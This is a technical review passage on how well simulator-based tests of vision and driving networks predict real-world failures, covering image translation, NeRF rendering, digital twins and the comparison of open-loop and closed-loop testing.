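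Two simulated robot arms, one with a suction gripper and one with a two-fingered gripper, each had to pick up three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt and place them on a pallet. For each arm, the team trained a YOLOv8 detector on 1,200 simulator images (240 for validation), and both reached an mAP of 0.98 on the validation images. A genetic search then varied the positions and angles of the boxes and the brightness of the light to find scenes where the detector got a box's position or angle wrong. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the arm moved according to the detector's output.

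Despite the high mAP, the suction arm failed in 532 of 1,093 random tests and 794 of 1,082 tests from the genetic search. The two-fingered arm failed far less often, in 27 of 1,100 random tests and 34 of 1,084 tests from the search. The mAP on simulator images therefore gave little indication of how often either arm would fail, even in the same simulator.

The tests also allowed boxes to be turned by up to 30°, slightly more than the 25° maximum in the training images, so roughly 42% of random test scenes would contain at least one box outside the training range. This may explain some of the suction arm's failures, though the two-fingered arm rarely failed with the same limits.

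The team also separated failures of the detector from failures of the rest of the system. For the suction arm, 97% of failures followed a wrong detection. About two thirds of the two-fingered arm's failures happened even though the detection was good enough, which tests on fixed images could not have revealed. For example, the open gripper sometimes hit a neighbouring box.

The team retrained the network on images from the failed and nearly failed scenes, then reran all 1,603 scenes, and the arms passed all but four. Because the retraining images came from these same scenes, the result does not show how the arms would do in new ones. The remaining failures led to proposals for changing the robot instead of the network, such as adding a short pause before it releases a box so that the arm can stop shaking.

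The team then collected about 100 real images for each arm. They tested the simulator-trained detectors on all of them, and for the comparisons that included real training images, they used about 60 for training and 20 for testing:

| Training | Suction gripper, mAP | Two-fingered gripper, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested on about 100 real images** | | |
| Simulator images | 0.911 | 0.723 |
| Simulator images, then simulated failures | 0.915 | 0.822 |
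| **Tested on about 20 real images** | | |
| Real images only | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Simulator images, then real images | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| Simulator images, simulated failures, then real images | 0.948 | 0.892 |

Most of the benefit came from ordinary simulator training, which raised mAP by 0.130 and 0.116 over real images alone. Adding the simulated failures raised it by another 0.012 and 0.021. With about 20 test images and one reported score per network, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Simulator training also shortened fine-tuning, from 26 passes through the real images to 6 for the suction arm and 12 for the other.

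Correcting more simulated failures did not bring a larger improvement on real images before fine-tuning. The suction detector trained on about 840 images of failures and near-failures and gained 0.004, while the other detector trained on about 150 and gained 0.099. The other detector had more room for improvement, and its simulated failures may also have been closer to the failures in the real images. As with SEDE, a control is missing, because the team did not report how well the detectors do on real images after training on the same number of additional random scenes.

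The two-fingered arm's detector still had the lower score after fine-tuning. Engineers at Sycodal attributed this to the real camera's fisheye distortion, which altered the outlines of the taller boxes. The simulated camera did not reproduce the distortion, so no search over box positions and lighting could have found this failure. The engineers recommended adding the distortion to the simulator or reducing it in the real camera.

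MARTENS has an advantage over SEDE because its search for failures doesn't use real images, so the 20 real test images remain a proper held-out set, though a very small one. But they test only the detector. The team left trials on the real robot to future work, and their simulated tests showed that an arm can fail half the time even with a detector that scores 0.98.

Ruan and colleagues' driving-planner experiments include a control that MARTENS lacks, an equal number of simulator scenes chosen without guidance. Choosing scenes based on the planner's failures raised its score by only 0.7 points out of 100 over that control, far less than SEDE's lead over random images. But their planner had far more real data than SEDE's networks, so well-chosen simulator scenes had less to add.

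## Making simulator test images look real

Both SEDE and MARTENS run the network on images straight from the renderer. A network trained on photographs may fail on these images only because they look artificial, and those failures are false alarms. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*. They tested detectors trained on street photographs, using other photographs and copies of them rendered from the same camera positions. One detector's mAP fell from 32.2% on the photographs to 13.5% on the copies, although the streets, cars and labels were the same.

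Engineers can use image translation to make the test images look like photographs, or they can fine-tune the network on rendered images until the artificial look affects its output less.

### Translating each image before the test

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand present DESIGNATE, a search method that translates every simulator image before testing the network on it. They first tried it on DeepLabV3, a network that assigns each pixel of a street photograph to a class such as road or car. DeepLabV3 had learned from 2,975 Cityscapes photographs. A test runs like this:

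1. The search picks a position and direction for a car in AirSim, an open-source simulator whose streets resemble American residential areas.
2. AirSim outputs a label map, an image in which each pixel's colour gives its class.
3. A translator called Pix2PixHD turns the label map into a realistic picture of a European street. The team trained it on Cityscapes photographs and their label maps. AirSim's own picture plays no part in this step.
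4. DeepLabV3 labels the realistic picture, and the team compares its answer with AirSim's label map. The score is the intersection over union for cars.
5. The search favours scenes with low scores that differ from the scenes it has already saved.

Pix2PixHD is a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them apart from real photographs.

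The team measures how much two scenes differ by comparing features from a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs. Comparing pixels would not work well, because turning the car slightly changes almost every pixel while the scene stays the same. The search minimises both the network's score and $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest saved image. It runs for 100 rounds of 12 scenes each and rejects scenes where the car has left the road, no other cars are visible, or cars cover 40% or more of the picture.

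### City streets and Mars

The second network labels rocks, sand and bedrock in photographs of Mars, and the team developed it in a project with the European Space Agency. They built a simple Mars simulator for it and averaged the score over all classes. For comparison, they ran the DESIGNATE search on raw simulator images, translated some random scenes, and tried DeepJanus, an older method. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar scenes where the network handles one correctly and fails on the other. These are the network's scores on the images from each method:

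| Test images | City, median | City, lowest quarter below | Mars, median | Mars, lowest quarter below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, translated | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| DESIGNATE search, raw | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| DESIGNATE search, translated | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| DeepJanus, raw | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| DeepJanus, translated | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

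On at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's translated city images, the network labeled no car pixels correctly. The images were also more varied than those from the other methods, with a median feature distance of 14.97, compared with 12.90 for the same search on raw images and 10.99 for random scenes. Without the variety goal, the median score fell further, to 0.67, but the images were more alike.

Attaoui and colleagues conclude from the city results that searching raw simulator images misses failures. In the Mars tests, raw images produced the most failures, but the team concludes that many of those were unrealistic. They therefore count finding more failures as a success in the city tests and finding fewer as a success in the Mars tests. Both conclusions may be right, but checking them would require real images of the same scenes, which the team did not have.

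Translation raised the network's median score in three of the four comparisons in the table, so it may make tests too easy. On Mars, the network's median score was 0.44 on 966 real test photographs and 0.64 on random translated scenes. The photographs may show harder terrain, but if they don't, the translated tests would give false confidence. In the city, the medians were close, at 0.82 on photographs and 0.85 on random translated scenes.

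### Whether the label stays true

DESIGNATE assumes that the realistic picture has a car wherever the label map has one. If the translator leaves a car out, the network gets a low score for not finding one, even though the picture doesn't show it.

This happened with TACTIC, another method in the comparison, which uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs. The network's median score was between 80% and 90% for sun, night and snow at night, but only 10% for rain and daytime snow. The team checked the rainy and snowy daytime pictures and could see no cars in them. An engineer who read only the scores would have reported rain as a hazard-triggering event.

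Pix2PixHD makes a similar mistake with distant cars, which disappear from the translated images. Attaoui and colleagues explain that the training photographs contain no cars that cover only a few pixels. They consider such cars irrelevant to driving, though distant cars may matter on a fast road.

The team added a filter to catch translations that break the label. It runs the network on the raw simulator image as well, and rejects the scene if

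$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{raw}} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{translated}} > 0.1$$

The reasoning is that a network trained on photographs should do better on the realistic version, so a large drop suggests the translator has lost something. They set the limit after inspecting pictures of random scenes. They used no such filter for the Mars images because they had not noticed any translated images that looked worse than the simulator's.

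The filter rejects translated images that have lost a car, but it also rejects those that reveal a real weakness the simulator images did not. Any translated image that passes the filter with a score of zero must have scored 0.1 or less before translation. In the city experiment, translation could therefore remove false alarms but could hardly uncover false confidence.

This makes the city results puzzling. At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's 721 translated images scored zero, so the raw images of about 180 scenes should have scored 0.1 or less. But when the team searched raw images directly, only about 60 of 1,190 (5%) scored 0.21 or less. Either that search missed many failures, or the filter accepted images that its formula should have rejected.

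The translator and the network also learned from the same photographs, so the network is unlikely to fail merely because the translated pictures differ from its training images. But the translator can only produce the kinds of cars, light and weather in those photographs, which are the kinds the network is best trained on. The search therefore varies very little besides the layout of the street. A label map also leaves out shadows, so a driver-monitoring test built this way could not include a shadow across the face.

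Developers could train the translator on photographs that the network was not trained on, such as ones from another season. Some failures would then come from the unfamiliar look, but the test would cover more conditions. Whichever photographs they use, they should keep the held-out real test set out of the translator's training data, because retraining the network on translated images would otherwise expose it to the look of its own test photographs.

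### Retraining on translated images

Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 images from each method to the original training set, retrained the networks ten times and tested them on real photographs (500 of city streets and 966 of Mars):

| Added training images | City, median | City, mean | Mars, median | Mars, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| None, but longer training | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
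| Random scenes, translated | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DESIGNATE search, raw | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE search, translated | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepJanus, raw | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeepJanus, translated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

DESIGNATE's translated images gave the best result in both settings and clearly beat raw images from the same type of search. With DeepJanus, translation made no difference on Mars and slightly lowered the scores in the city. The results therefore don't fully support the team's advice to always add a trained GAN to this kind of testing.

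They also treat the improvement as evidence that the translated images are realistic, reasoning that unrealistic images would have helped little or not at all. But the raw DeepJanus images raised the city median from 0.82 to 0.87, the second-best result. An image can evidently be useful for training without looking real, so its usefulness in training is weak evidence that it makes a valid test.

### Newer translators

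A label map omits most of the information a simulator has about a scene. *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives its translator the depth, surface direction and base colour at every pixel of a video, along with how metallic and rough the material is. The translator is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and a text prompt sets the weather and time of day. Lu and colleagues first trained it on simulated videos, where these properties are exact. They then froze the weights from that training and adapted the model to real driving videos, where the properties are only estimates. Freezing the weights kept errors in the estimates from degrading what the model had already learned.

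Lu and colleagues compared four translators on videos from CARLA. Three AI models, a mix of commercial and open ones, judged NeuralSRender's frames the most realistic and those of an older method, DiffusionRenderer, the least. But DiffusionRenderer had the lower geometric error, at 0.0302 compared with 0.0324 for NeuralSRender. The difference is small, but a test engineer would care more about geometry than realism, because the labels still fit the frames only if the geometry is preserved. Lu and colleagues used their videos to train networks and did not try them for testing.

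For closed-loop tests, engineers can judge a translator by how well a system drives on its output. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with a miniature car and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. They trained a translator on 2,559 pairs of simulator and real images showing the same view. A driving network trained on real images strayed an average of 28.0 cm from the route in the twin, and translating the twin's images cut this to 13.1 cm.

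So more than half of the error in the twin came from the look of the images. The twin may still overstate the error even with translated images, because a small network trained on real images had an error of only 6.1 cm on the physical track. Couto and colleagues do not say whether it was the same network.

Couto and colleagues compared three translators and kept the one with the lowest route error in the twin, which suited their purpose of producing training data. For testing, the best translator is the one whose route error comes closest to the error on the physical track. Choosing the lowest error could favour a translator that makes driving easier than it really is, for instance by rendering the lane markings too clearly.

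In *Sim2Real Diffusion*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025) translate in the opposite direction, converting each real camera frame into the simulator's style as the vehicle drives, so a network trained only in simulation never has to process a real image. They report that this narrows the gap in appearance by more than 40%. Simulator tests of the driving network should then be more informative, because it receives similar images on the road. But the translator becomes part of the vehicle, and if it removes a pedestrian from a frame, the network cannot brake for them. Samak and colleagues also rate their method as poor on real-time operation.

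### Making the network less sensitive to rendering

Lindström and colleagues changed the network rather than the test images. Their images came from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that is fitted to photographs of a recorded drive and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. Engineers could use it to test what would have happened if the car had been in a different lane. The NeRF had not been fitted to the photographs used for comparison.

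They measured agreement as well as accuracy. They treated the network's detections on photographs as the truth and scored its detections on rendered images against them, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. Identical detections would give 100%. Unlike average accuracy, this shows whether the network makes the same mistakes on both kinds of image.

The team fine-tuned networks that had already trained on photographs, using several kinds of altered images. Adding noise, blur and colour changes helped some networks and not others. Replacing some of the photographs with NeRF images helped all of them. The third method used a translator to give ordinary photographs the typical flaws of NeRF images. It is the same type of translator as DESIGNATE's, but used to make images look less real, and it is much cheaper than fitting a NeRF to every training scene. These are the results of the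 third method, in per cent, for three object detectors and for MapTRv2, which draws a map of lane lines and road edges:

| Network | Photographs, before | Rendered, before | Agreement, before | Photographs, after | Rendered, after | Agreement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 57.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 67.9 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 80.7 |
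| MapTRv2 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 67.1 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 73.9 |

Agreement rose for all four networks, but PETR's mAP on photographs fell by 7.2 points. That drop accounted for more than half of the 13.1-point reduction in the gap between its mAP scores on photographs and rendered images. Fine-tuning PETR on actual NeRF images worked better, with an mAP of 35.1% on photographs and 29.3% on rendered images, and an agreement of 70.7%.

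A developer who uses this remedy has to put the fine-tuned network in the car, because the tests apply to that network and the original could behave differently. If fine-tuning lowers the network's score on photographs by seven points, the developer is making the product worse to make it easier to test.

The agreement figures apply only to viewpoints close to those of the recorded drive. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual camera sideways, BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4% to 68.3% at one metre and 59.5% at two. They used a smaller set of scenes for this test and adjusted the detections for the shift. There are no photographs from the shifted positions, so nobody can say how much of the fall comes from poorer images and how much from harder scenes.

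An experiment with MapTRv2 suggests that rendering flaws and weaknesses in the network both lower scores. The network's mAP was only 5.2% when the virtual car was turned 90 degrees from its recorded direction. Adding rotated NeRF images to the training set raised this to 17.3%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 26.6% to 27.5%. Part of the low score was therefore due to a real weakness of the network, which had rarely encountered such angles in training, rather than to the renderer.

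### Whether realism predicts agreement

If a measure of image quality could predict how closely tests on translated images match tests on photographs, engineers could check a translator without running the network on pairs of images. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tried 13 such measures in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, using paired simulator and real images for two tasks: detecting vehicles in 1,064 street scenes and steering a miniature car in 197 track scenes.

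They also used two translators, pix2pix and CycleGAN. They trained pix2pix, the forerunner of Pix2PixHD, on label maps and photographs. CycleGAN learns from simulator images and photographs that do not match. It translates an image to the other style and back, and its training penalises any difference from the original. This encourages it to keep the content, but does not guarantee that a car will still be a car in the translated image. The team saved each translator at three stages of training.

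For vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN made the network's level of error indistinguishable from its level on photographs. For steering, both translators did this at some stage of training. A translator that works for one task may therefore fail at another.

Measures of image quality did not transfer between tasks either. One common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the translated image with the photograph pixel by pixel, and is higher when they are closer. If it predicted test quality, it would correlate negatively with the network's error. The second row of this table shows a measure that Lambertenghi and Stocco designed themselves, which should correlate positively:

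| Measure | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Steering, CycleGAN | Steering, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.33 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Errors in the class that matters | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

With pix2pix and vehicles, the network tended to make larger errors on images that were closer to the photographs by this measure. The team's own measure, which does better, uses a second network to label the translated image and counts that network's errors for a single class, vehicles in one task and road in the other. In effect, it checks whether the original label is still true, regardless of how real the image looks. Even so, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the first network's error, and for the best CycleGAN the correlation was 0.15.

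Lindström and colleagues found a clearer link using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image classifier computes for a set of generated images and a set of real ones. BEVFormer's detections on rendered images and on photographs agreed more in driving sequences with a lower FID. LPIPS, which is also based on network features, worked about as well, and pixel-based measures were somewhat weaker.

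The studies probably differ because their images had different kinds of flaws. Lindström and colleagues tested one renderer, so a worse FID mostly meant more of the same kind of damage, and they averaged over whole sequences. The translators that Lambertenghi and Stocco tested can produce a convincing street with one car missing, which hardly changes the overall look but ruins the test. FID is therefore more useful for tracking one renderer's quality than for choosing among translators.

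Measures of realism also miss errors in the simulated camera's geometry, which realistic textures would not correct. When Couto and colleagues widened the field of view in their digital twin from 58 degrees, which matches the real camera, to 120 degrees, the average route error fell from 35.6 cm to 3.3 cm. This changed the error more than their translator did, and it made the driving network look better in simulation than on the physical track.

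Comparing average scores is not enough either. After fine-tuning, MapTRv2 scored almost the same on photographs and rendered images, but the agreement between its two sets of answers was only 73.9%. A developer who relies on translated or rendered tests therefore needs some real images of the same scenes, and these should include the hazards under test. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time, so their agreement figures do not cover some of the conditions in which a camera is most likely to fail.

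## Running the same tests in simulation and in the physical world

A safety test usually produces a pass or fail for the whole vehicle, based for example on whether it stayed in its lane. To find out how often simulated results hold on the road, engineers run the same scenarios in a simulator and with a physical vehicle, then compare each pair of results. This is expensive and dangerous with full-size cars, so researchers often use model cars indoors.

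### What to count

Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios both ways. In this invented example, 50 fail in reality, simulation flags 100 as failures, and 30 scenarios are in both groups:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Simulation produces 70 false alarms and misses 20 real failures, and these misses are the cases of false confidence. Only 30% of the failures it flags are real, and it finds 60% of the real failures.

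The simulated and physical verdicts agree in 910 scenarios, or 91%. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare, because a simulator that passed every scenario would agree 95% of the time and find no failures. A team should separately report the share of simulated failures that are real (30%) and the share of real failures that the simulator finds (60%). A simulated pass is still somewhat informative here, since it lowers the chance of a real failure from 5% to 2.2%.

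Repeated physical tests don't always give the same result either. If a scenario fails half the time on the road, two physical runs of it will disagree half the time, and no simulator can match a single physical run more often than that. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues write that some simulators also give different outcomes when engineers repeat a run. Engineers therefore need to repeat both the simulated and the physical tests when comparing them.

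### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a Donkey Car, an open-source model car at 1:16 scale, on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 cm wide. They built the digital twin's track from a photograph of the real one and matched the virtual camera to the car's. They tested three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which each compute a steering angle from camera images. The team trained one copy of each network on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and another on 30 laps of the real track. Every copy then drove 50 laps in the environment where it was trained without leaving the track.

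To provoke failures, the team altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each. With three networks this made 285 tests, which they ran for one lap in each world. A test counts as a failure if the car leaves the track, even briefly:

| Corruption | Tests | Passes in simulation | Passes on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
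| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast, brightness and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close, but they cover partly different tests. Another count in the paper lists 86 simulated passes instead of 88, and 25 of those 86 tests (29%) failed on the real car. In 21 of the 25, the car could not get back onto the track.

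Combining the two counts gives a rough version of the table in the invented example. Simulation found about 180 of the 206 real failures (87%), and about 18 of its 197 flags were false alarms. The verdicts agreed in about 84% of tests. Simulation found a larger share of the real failures than in the invented example, and a much smaller share of its flags were false, partly because the tests were so hard. A strong enough corruption will make a network fail in both simulation and the physical world, and when about 70% of runs fail in each, even unrelated verdicts would agree 59% of the time.

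Stocco and colleagues report lower agreement, 58%, because they compared severity instead of pass or fail. Their score depends on whether the car recovered and on which fifth of the track it left, so a test that fails in both settings can still count as a mismatch. The outcome was more severe on the real car in 27% of tests and more severe in simulation in 15%.

The danger of false confidence was greatest for changes in contrast, brightness and saturation, where the simulated car passed more than twice as many tests as the real one. Real lighting already varies, so an added change in brightness may push a real image further from the training images than it would push a simulated image. This is only a guess, which the tests can't confirm or rule out. The tests also don't show how the car would handle real weather, because the team added fog and snow digitally, even to the real car's images.

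Deliberate attacks gave the opposite result. The team computed a fixed pattern that pushes a network's steering to one side and added it to the camera images. In 36 matched tests, 32 attacks succeeded in simulation and 22 on the real car. Every attack that worked on the real car also worked in simulation, so the simulator's only errors were ten false alarms. Stocco and colleagues conclude that engineers can test such attacks in simulation alone. Since the evidence is 36 tests on three networks, it reasonably supports using simulation as a first screen but is weak support for a general rule.

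Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which simulated passes would fail on the real car. They ran a network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the spread of its answers as a measure of uncertainty. Of the 86 simulated passes, the 42 with above-median uncertainty included 21 of the 25 that failed in reality. Skipping the other 44 would have roughly halved the physical testing but missed four failures, in all of which the car left the track for good. They put the missed failures at 5%, apparently 4 out of 86 tests, but those four are 19% of the 21 failures in which the car left the track for good.

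### Making one part real at a time

Using separate networks for each world makes mismatches hard to explain, since they may come from the networks instead of the simulator. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same network everywhere. They trained a DAVE-2 on nearly 180,000 images from 50 real laps with obstacles (counting mirrored copies) and on no simulator images. They then tested it in four ways:

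- In simulation, both the car and the images are simulated.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car moves around the room while the network receives simulated images. Tracking cameras measure the car's position, and the simulator renders the view from there.
- In mixed reality, the network receives the real car's camera images with simulated obstacles drawn into them.
- In reality, the car, the images and the obstacles are all real.

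The team also tested a system without a neural network, which finds obstacles by grouping the points from a depth sensor. The easy scenario had obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard one had obstacles in and just after a bend. The remaining scenario took place in a different room, with an unfamiliar track and a cluttered background. These are the numbers of failed runs:

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
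|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Over its 13 runs, the network failed five times in simulation and three times in reality, but never in the same scenario. The simulated tests therefore raised five false alarms and missed all three real failures. Comparing only the totals would make the simulator seem just slightly too strict.

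The false alarms in the hard scenario came from the simulated images. The simulated car turned left too tightly, with a radius of about 1 metre where the real car needed 1.8, but the network failed just as often when a real car drove and only the images were simulated. With real images and simulated obstacles, it stopped failing.

In the new room, the network failed with a real background but passed with a simulated one. The team suggests that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid how different the room looked from the one used for training.

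For the depth-sensor system, the team traced the missed failures to perception, where the simulated sensor had been too good. When they gave the system the exact positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs of the hard scenario both in simulation and in reality.

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every scenario. In the new room, this was almost inevitable because the images contained the real background that the network struggled with. Mixed reality requires the physical car and room, so it can't replace large numbers of simulated tests. It is mainly useful for testing hazards that engineers can draw into a real image but would not stage, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

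Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often verdicts agree in general. Both experiments also used slow model cars without traffic, and as the 2026 survey points out, small-scale physical tests alone don't show what a full-size car would do.

### When two simulators disagree

A developer without a physical vehicle might hope to check one simulator against another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, testing PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a minimal scene of a car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the speeds of the car and pedestrian, and the pedestrian's starting point and direction. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator that ended in a collision or a near miss.

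The team called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then reran each scenario in the other simulator:

| Simulator used for the search | Unsafe there | Of these, unsafe in the other | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34%) | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (90%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The same two simulators agree in 53% or 94% of scenarios, depending on which of them supplied the scenarios, so an agreement rate reflects the set of scenarios as much as the simulator. A search also favours scenarios that turn out badly in its own simulator, and some of these will turn out better elsewhere. If engineers rerun only the failures from such a search on a test track, they will learn how many are false alarms, but they also need to rerun some of the passes to learn how many failures the simulator missed.

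Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that became safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. The starting settings were the same, but the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian differently. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian it had missed in PreScan.

Borg and colleagues also looked for rules that explain the failures, much as SEDE does. In PreScan, the clearest warning sign was a car speed above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding the simulators shared was that every scenario at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. A rule that SEDE learns from one simulator may therefore hold only in that simulator, and engineers should try it in another before they arrange photographs to test it.

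Borg and colleagues ran no physical tests, so it is unknown which simulator was right. They recommend using more than one. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, turned this advice into a method called digital siblings. They generated roads separately for two general-purpose simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, and ran every road in both. The method predicts a failure only if the simulators agree on it. It predicted the failures of steering networks better than either simulator alone. But these failures occurred in a digital twin of a model car, not in the car itself, and Stocco and colleagues had found that a twin of such a car can also give wrong test results.

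Requiring agreement is also a choice about which mistakes to accept. Suppose the team in the invented example adds another simulator with the same error rates, and that the two make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for predicting a failure | Real failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails | 30 of 50 | 70 |
| Both fail | 18 of 50 | 5 |
| At least one fails | 42 of 50 | 135 |

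Counting a failure only when it occurs in both simulators removes almost all the false alarms, which suits engineers who have little time for debugging, but it raises the number of missed failures from 20 to 32. For a safety test, following up on a failure in either simulator makes more sense. Real simulators probably share some weaknesses, so adding a second one would change the numbers less than it does here.

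### Why small errors can end in a lane departure

Testing a network on recorded images is much cheaper than letting it drive, so developers would like open-loop results to predict closed-loop ones. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of results for Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three steering networks from a public competition. All three had learned from the same 33,808 frames of real driving video. The team ran each network through 90 PreScan scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic.

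In the open-loop test, the network had to predict the right steering angle for each image along a correct drive, with an average error below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test it steered the simulated car and had to stay within about a metre of the lane's centre. These are the results for all three networks together:

| | Passes closed-loop test | Fails closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes open-loop test | 44 | 150 |
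| Fails open-loop test | 2 | 74 |

The open-loop test found only 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures (33%), though only 2 of its 76 flags were false alarms. The two tests gave different results for 46% of scenarios with Autumn, 63% with Chauffeur and 60% with Komanda. In one scenario, the network steered the car more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane even though its error stayed below 1° on every image.

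Some simple geometry shows how this can happen. If the front wheels point slightly the wrong way, the car drifts sideways and also keeps turning, so the drift speeds up. For a small constant error of $e$ radians, its distance from the intended path after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$y \approx \frac{v^2\,e\,t^2}{2\ell}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $\ell$ is the distance between the front and rear axles. Take a car with $\ell=2.7$ metres at 30 km/h. A constant error of 1° puts it a metre off course in about two seconds. If the error instead alternates between 1° left and 1° right at 20 images per second, the car is only about 2 cm off after the same time. The average error is 1° in both cases.

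A driving network can also correct its errors, because its next image shows that the car has moved. Suppose it has a constant error of 1° to the left but steers back by $k$ degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. If the car doesn't overshoot, it settles $1/k$ metres left of centre, where the two cancel. This offset is 20 cm with $k=5$ and 2 metres with $k=0.5$, which is outside the lane. An open-loop test can't distinguish these networks if the recorded car always stayed near the centre, because $k$ affects the steering only when the car is off-centre.

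Higher accuracy on images therefore does not necessarily mean safer driving. Fine-tuning could lower a network's average error on photographs while weakening its response to off-centre views, especially if the photographs come from careful drivers who never stray. The 2025 model-car experiments included laps in which the car left the track and returned, which gives a network examples of how to recover.

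Some of the disagreement that Ul Haq and colleagues measured comes from how they set up the comparison. They chose the 2.5° limit by assuming that a car pointing 2.5° off course for 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h moves about a metre sideways. But a constant steering error keeps turning the car, and by the formula above it would drift about four metres in that time, so the open-loop limit is too loose. The open-loop score is also an average over the drive, while the closed-loop score is taken from the worst moment. Halving the limit to 1.25° changed the counts, but open-loop testing still gave more optimistic results.

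Closed-loop driving showed little sign of correcting large average errors. Only two scenarios failed the open-loop test but passed the closed-loop one. Both were close to the limits, and the team found that the cars passed only because the roads were short. Open-loop tests can therefore justify rejecting a steering network, but they are not enough to justify accepting one.

Ul Haq and colleagues then tried to learn which scenarios need only the open-loop test, using more than 700 scenarios in total. None of their rules predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. For Autumn, the tests disagreed on 95% of curved roads, but Chauffeur's results showed no such pattern.

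The experiment with the model car and its simulated twin supports the same conclusion. The distributions of the networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and in the physical world, but the cars took different paths. Delays in the real car's steering and motors, which would not appear in a test on images, could explain the difference.

### How the training route could change agreement

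The result of a simulated test depends on how the network was trained as well as on the simulator. A network trained in the simulator may rely on image details that no camera reproduces, so it may pass tests in that simulator and fail on the road. A network fine-tuned only on real images can lose accuracy on simulator images, so it may fail simulated tests that it would pass on the road.

Fine-tuning could therefore exchange false confidence for false alarms. These numbers are invented, again for 1,000 scenarios:

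| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on real images only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in reality | 400 | 50 |
| Failures in simulation | 50 | 300 |
| Failures in both | 45 | 40 |
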